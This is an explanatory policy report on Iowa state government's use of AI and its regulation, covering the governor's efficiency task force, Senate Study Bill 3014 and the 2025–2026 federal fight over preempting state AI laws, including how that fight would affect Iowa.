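The best-documented use of AI is in offices the policy does not bind. The Iowa House and the governor's office used an AI program called Legible to analyze and track bills during the 2025 session, as Marchel Hoff reported in *Iowa Legislature used AI program for 2025 session* (2025). Its "bill chat" feature lets users ask questions about a bill's text. Zack Krawiec, one of its creators, said the company had found no pure inaccuracies on the platform that session, but he was hoping to renew the contract. The governor's office and both House caucuses declined to comment. The company's other clients included legislative liaisons for agencies, some of whom probably have to follow the policy.

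### The governor's efficiency task force

In February 2025, Reynolds created a task force, named after the federal Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), to recommend savings and better uses of technology, "such as artificial intelligence," according to the Office of the Governor of Iowa (2025). Most of its members were business leaders. In August, its technology group recommended AI and robotic process automation for repetitive tasks, and more fraud detection, as Marchel Hoff reported in *Iowa DOGE Task Force considers performance-based teacher pay, changes to county services* (2025). The DOM's definition of AI excludes robotic process automation and might exclude some fraud models, so agencies could follow parts of this advice without being subject to the AI policy.

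The task force also discussed cutting technology procurement rules that slow agencies down (Iowa Public Radio, 2025). The procurement review is where the DOM can stop a bad AI purchase, so a faster review would help agencies only if it still caught risky purchases. In September, a member recommended simpler procurement and common standards for AI and data governance (Iowa Public Radio, 2025). Common standards could make a faster review safer because the DOM would not have to judge each tool from scratch.

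Reynolds released the final report on October 21. Several of its 45 recommendations concerned AI in government processes, and Reynolds said the state had "made great strides" in using AI to improve efficiency, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Gov. Reynolds releases final Iowa DOGE Task Force recommendations* (2025). The article gives no figures for tools, users or savings. The Office of the Governor of Iowa (2025) announced that Reynolds planned to review the recommendations with cabinet members before deciding which to carry out.

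### Senate Study Bill 3014

In the next session, Senator Charlie McClintock, a Republican from Alburnett who chaired the Senate Technology Committee, proposed a law on state agencies' use of AI. LegiScan's *IA SSB3014* (2026) lists the bill's introduction date as January 13, 2026.

The Iowa Legislature's *Senate Study Bill 3014* would have required the DOM to keep an inventory of agencies' AI systems, post it online and send the legislature an updated version every January. The DOM could have withheld details if publishing them would endanger security. The bill would have covered all three branches of state government and elected officials, including the courts and the governor's office, which the DOM's policy does not bind.

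The bill's definition of AI was also better suited to scoring tools, because it covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions that may directly affect the public, including decisions about benefits, policing and child welfare. The inventory would probably have included a machine-learning model that flags benefit claims for fraud, but it might have left out the agency's note-taker, because a meeting summary usually has no direct effect on the public.

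Each agency would also have had to list on its website any software that largely automates or replaces human decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay, promotion and discipline. Agencies would have had to post a description, a start date and a summary of the software's purpose within 90 days of using it, and report to the legislature every year.

Other provisions would have barred agencies from using AI in a way that affected collective bargaining rights, changed employees' terms of employment, or led to dismissal, an involuntary transfer or a cut in pay or regular hours. An agency could still have used AI to help choose among job applicants if it disclosed the tool.

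The broadest provision would have barred agencies from transferring any existing duty of a state employee to an AI system. For example, if employees answered the public's questions about benefits, the agency apparently could not have given that work to a chatbot, even if every employee kept the same job and pay. This would have conflicted with the task force's advice to use AI for repetitive tasks.

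Only unions representing state employees registered in favor of the bill, according to Iowa Capital Dispatch's *How is AI being used by state employees in Iowa?*. Peter Hird of the Iowa Federation of Labor told the subcommittee that state workers deserved dignity and respect. Tom Chapman of the Iowa Catholic Conference, which was leaning toward support, warned that handing decisions to AI could weaken people's sense of responsibility. Senator Liz Bennett, a Democrat from Cedar Rapids, backed the bill because AI can misread data or make things up, and someone could lose an opportunity or a job as a result.

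Andrew Ritland, speaking for the Mahaska County attorney's office, called the ban on transferring duties "short sighted" and argued that uses of AI such as compiling data would save labor and public money. Other groups worried that the bill's broad definitions would keep agencies from using AI to work more efficiently.

Ritland's objection is strong. The bill separately protected employees from losing jobs, pay or hours because of AI, so the ban on transferring duties would mostly have blocked changes that did not cause those losses. The inventory would not have stopped agencies from using AI, so the objection does not apply to it.

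McClintock promised to address the concerns before taking the bill to the full committee, and the subcommittee recommended passage on January 27, 2026. LegiScan lists no later action. The chatbot law was the only bill directly about AI to pass that session, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency. Supporters would need a new draft in 2027.

The DOM could compile much of the inventory without a new law. The Iowa Code already lets the CIO require Supported Entities to report the technology they use, in whatever form the department chooses. The DOM could ask them to list their AI systems, then publish the results. To cover everything in McClintock's bill, it would also need the cooperation of the courts, the legislature and elected officials.

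## Iowa and the federal moratorium on state AI laws, May 2025 to December 2026

On May 13, 2025, six weeks after the DOM's generative AI policy took effect, the US House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ban that might have made the policy unenforceable. The ban was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package.

### The House's ten-year ban

The committee's wording, which the trade group NAIA quoted to members of Congress, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The House changed the text before the floor vote. The new version covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" systems that had entered interstate commerce, and it exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state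 level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. All the yes votes came from Republicans, and two Republicans voted no, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025). Iowa's four members, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, Ashley Hinson, Zach Nunn and Randy Feenstra, all voted yes. Miller-Meeks had also supported the Energy and Commerce Committee's part of the bill, which the committee passed 30 to 24 on party lines.

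Those votes are weak evidence of what the four thought of the moratorium, because it was part of a large package that also included tax cuts and changes to Medicaid. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said in June that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have opposed it. The four Iowans voted for the bill again on July 3, after the Senate removed the moratorium.

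### What the House text would have blocked in Iowa

House Study Bill 294 had stalled in March, but if Iowa had enacted it, the U.S. House's moratorium text would have blocked enforcement of most of it. The bill's main division regulated AI systems directly, and the attorney general could enforce it only through civil suits. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed Colorado's similar act among the laws states could no longer enforce. Iowa's legislature could still have passed the bill, but the Cedar Rapids bank could have skipped its impact assessment without risking a lawsuit from the attorney general.

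The bill's short division on elections made it a misdemeanor to willfully leave AI-generated campaign material unlabeled. It would probably have survived the moratorium, which exempted criminal penalties. The exemption would also have protected Iowa's two 2024 laws on sexual deepfakes. But Iowa could not have used the bill to fine a bank that ignored signs of discrimination in its lending model.

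The House text appeared to exempt general laws that treat AI like other technology with a comparable function. The Iowa Civil Rights Act fits that description, so a rejected loan applicant could probably still have sued for discrimination. The moratorium would mainly have removed the preventive duties, such as testing and recordkeeping, that might have helped the applicant discover the discrimination.

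It is less clear how the ban would have affected the DOM's policy. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, read the ban as covering state policies on buying and using commercial AI, but not rules for AI that a state develops itself. On that reading, the DOM could no longer have enforced its rule against using the free version of ChatGPT without approval, but it could still have applied its policy to a chatbot built by state programmers.

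Cantwell was campaigning against the moratorium and had reason to read it broadly. The policy consists largely of instructions to state employees, and a court might have doubted that Congress meant to stop a state from telling its own staff which software to use. A state can also decline a purchase without enforcing anything. The most likely challenger would have been a vendor that lost a sale because the DOM refused approval.

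The moratorium would also have applied to laws passed later. If it had taken effect when Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025, it would have lasted until July 2035. The requirements of Iowa's 2026 chatbot law, which the attorney general enforces through civil suits, apply from July 2027, so the state could not have enforced them for their first eight years.

### The Senate's condition on broadband money

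Senate Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions mainly about nonbudgetary policy. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ten-year moratorium to federal money. A state would have had to comply to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. BEAD pays for internet connections in poorly served areas, many of them rural.

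Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the June 5 text applied to $500 million in new BEAD money. But the text's wording left some doubt about whether it also applied to the program's original $42.5 billion. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reports that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, asked the committee to make clear that only the new money was affected.

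The difference was large for Iowa, which was allotted about $415 million from the original program. An equal split of the new money among the 50 states would have given each $10 million. Iowa could plausibly have given up $10 million to keep an AI law it valued, but losing $415 million would have been much harder to accept.

### The governors' letter

Reynolds was one of 17 Republican governors who signed a letter on June 27, 2025, asking Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to remove the moratorium from the bill. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led the effort, according to her office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*.

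The governors praised the rest of the bill and supported Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. They objected that Congress would suspend state protections for ten years, without a proper public debate, while waiting for federal rules that did not yet exist. They called the states "laboratories of democracy" and argued that competition with China did not justify sacrificing Americans' health and safety.

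The governors cited Utah's requirement that businesses disclose their use of AI, a civil rule that the House text would have blocked. They also cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, especially children, but the House text would have spared any such ban that carried criminal penalties. The governors described a prohibition, which fit the House text better than the Senate's, because the Senate text would have let a state keep its laws by refusing the money.

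The letter does not mention an Iowa law. Reynolds's signature shows that she wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI, but not which regulations she wanted in Iowa. She could have signed the letter and vetoed House Study Bill 294 without contradicting herself.

Inside Privacy also counts 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the moratorium's opponents, so at least one Iowa legislator objected. The count does not show whether Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, did. Not signing would not mean she supported the moratorium, since an attorney general may stay off a joint letter because of its wording or because the governor is already handling the issue.

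### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not reasonably follow 50 different sets of AI rules. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told StateScoop that a "patchwork of conflicting state regulations" would hold American companies back in competing with China. Grover Norquist, president of the conservative anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, made a similar argument in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium*, noting that AI crosses state lines.

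The vendor in the Cedar Rapids example might sell its loan model in 30 states. If each state defined a high-risk system differently and required its own documents, the vendor would need 30 legal reviews of the same product. A large company could afford them more easily than a new competitor.

Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* challenged the governors' appeal to states' rights, arguing that a vote against the moratorium was a vote to give power to California. A company that changes its model to satisfy California will often sell the same version everywhere, so Iowans may end up with rules made by legislators they cannot vote for, even if Iowa keeps its own power to regulate.

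That is a good argument for a national standard, but the moratorium would have suspended state rules for ten years without putting federal requirements in their place. The argument applies better to the 2026 bills, which paired preemption with federal requirements.

### The 99 to 1 vote

Just before the final votes, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared the moratorium would override her state's protection of artists' voices from AI imitation. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws, including some on child safety. But the privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out that even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

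That condition could have greatly weakened the exemption. Iowa's later chatbot law, for example, might have qualified as a child safety law, but an operator could have argued in court that notices to minors every three hours were a disproportionate burden. Cantwell also objected that the compromise would give technology companies a new shield against lawsuits, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

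Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). All 100 senators voted, so Iowa's Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst both voted to strike the moratorium.

PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium. After the compromise collapsed, senators who supported the moratorium had little to gain from a losing vote to keep it. The 99 votes therefore included both supporters and opponents of preemption, and the tally doesn't show which group Grassley and Ernst belonged to.

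Neither senator appears to have commented publicly on the moratorium. At about that time, Chuck Grassley was promoting his own bill to protect employees of AI companies who report problems to the federal government, according to his office's *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*. A senator could support that bill while either supporting or opposing the moratorium.

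### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress returned to preemption within five months. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members who dislike one provision are under pressure to accept it with the rest. The final bill left preemption out.

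On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some BEAD funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). These funds were for purposes other than building networks.

The order could not repeal a state law, so the task force had to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's original act, but the state replaced it before any court ruled.

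The order still influenced lawmaking in Iowa. The clearest sign is Sorensen's plan to narrow House Study Bill 647, on chatbots, in response to a threat to federal funding rather than a court ruling. The order did not stop the legislature from passing a different chatbot bill. It also directed the administration to exempt state laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI from its preemption proposals. These categories fit most of the chatbot law and the DOM's policy.

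### The proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that federal law can displace a state law even though Congress never expressly said so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. If courts accepted the FTC's theory, a revived House Study Bill 294 could face the same challenge, because its central duties closely resemble those in Colorado's original act.

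Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Four other House members joined them, none from Iowa.

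That line between development and use would have divided the duties in House Study Bill 294. Trahan's office cited a California law requiring public summaries of training data as an example of what the draft would preempt. The Iowa bill would have required the vendor to give the bank a similar summary, so the draft might have preempted that duty but left in place the bank's duty to complete an impact assessment. The bank would then have had to assess a model without a right to the documents it needed.

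Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they handled catastrophic risks, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. A small vendor of loan-scoring software would have had no such duties. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that states could no longer go further than Congress.

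Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and state procurement rules, according to Broadband Breakfast, so it probably wouldn't preempt the chatbot law or the DOM's policy. House Study Bill 294 would have required a vendor to report discrimination to the attorney general, and a court might treat that as incident reporting. But most of the bank's duties would fall under the exception for deployers.

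On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones. Iowa has no law on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, so the federal rules would apply there, and the legislature could add stricter ones later.

A federal floor would not give companies the single rule they want. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association called for a consistent national standard and warned that some services might leave states where compliance was too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would leave catastrophic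 risks to Congress and issues such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He opposed even a three-year ban on state AI laws because AI changes so quickly.

In November, the National Governors Association proposed a similar division, in which federal rules would cover national risks and states would protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Reynolds's 2025 letter is compatible with that division, but it does not show whether she would accept a narrow federal law like the FRONTIER Act. The governors had objected to a much broader ban that came with no federal protections.

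### Congress and Iowa after the 2026 election

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled House.

Rob Sand won the Iowa governorship on November 3, 2026, the first Democrat elected to the office since 2006, according to CBS News' *Democrat Rob Sand wins Iowa governor's race, defeating MAHA Republican Zach Lahn* (2026). Barton (2026) reported in *Sand, Grassley signal room for cooperation as Iowa returns to divided government* that Sand will have to work with Republicans in the legislature. Pat Grassley, named in that headline, is the speaker of the Iowa House and a grandson of Senator Chuck Grassley.

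Sand does not appear to have taken a public position on preemption. Both candidates for governor proposed that the state regulate data centers, according to 1430 KASI's *Iowa Governor Candidates Propose State Data Center Regulation* (2026), but a state can regulate those buildings without regulating the AI models that run in them.

Josh Turek, a Democratic state representative, defeated Hinson for Ernst's open Senate seat (Skinner and Commander, 2026, *Josh Turek defeats Ashley Hinson in Iowa Senate race*). His campaign criticized Hinson's vote for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but over its Medicaid cuts rather than the AI moratorium (Turek for Iowa, *Pushing for Change*). Like Sand, Turek has no known position on preemption.
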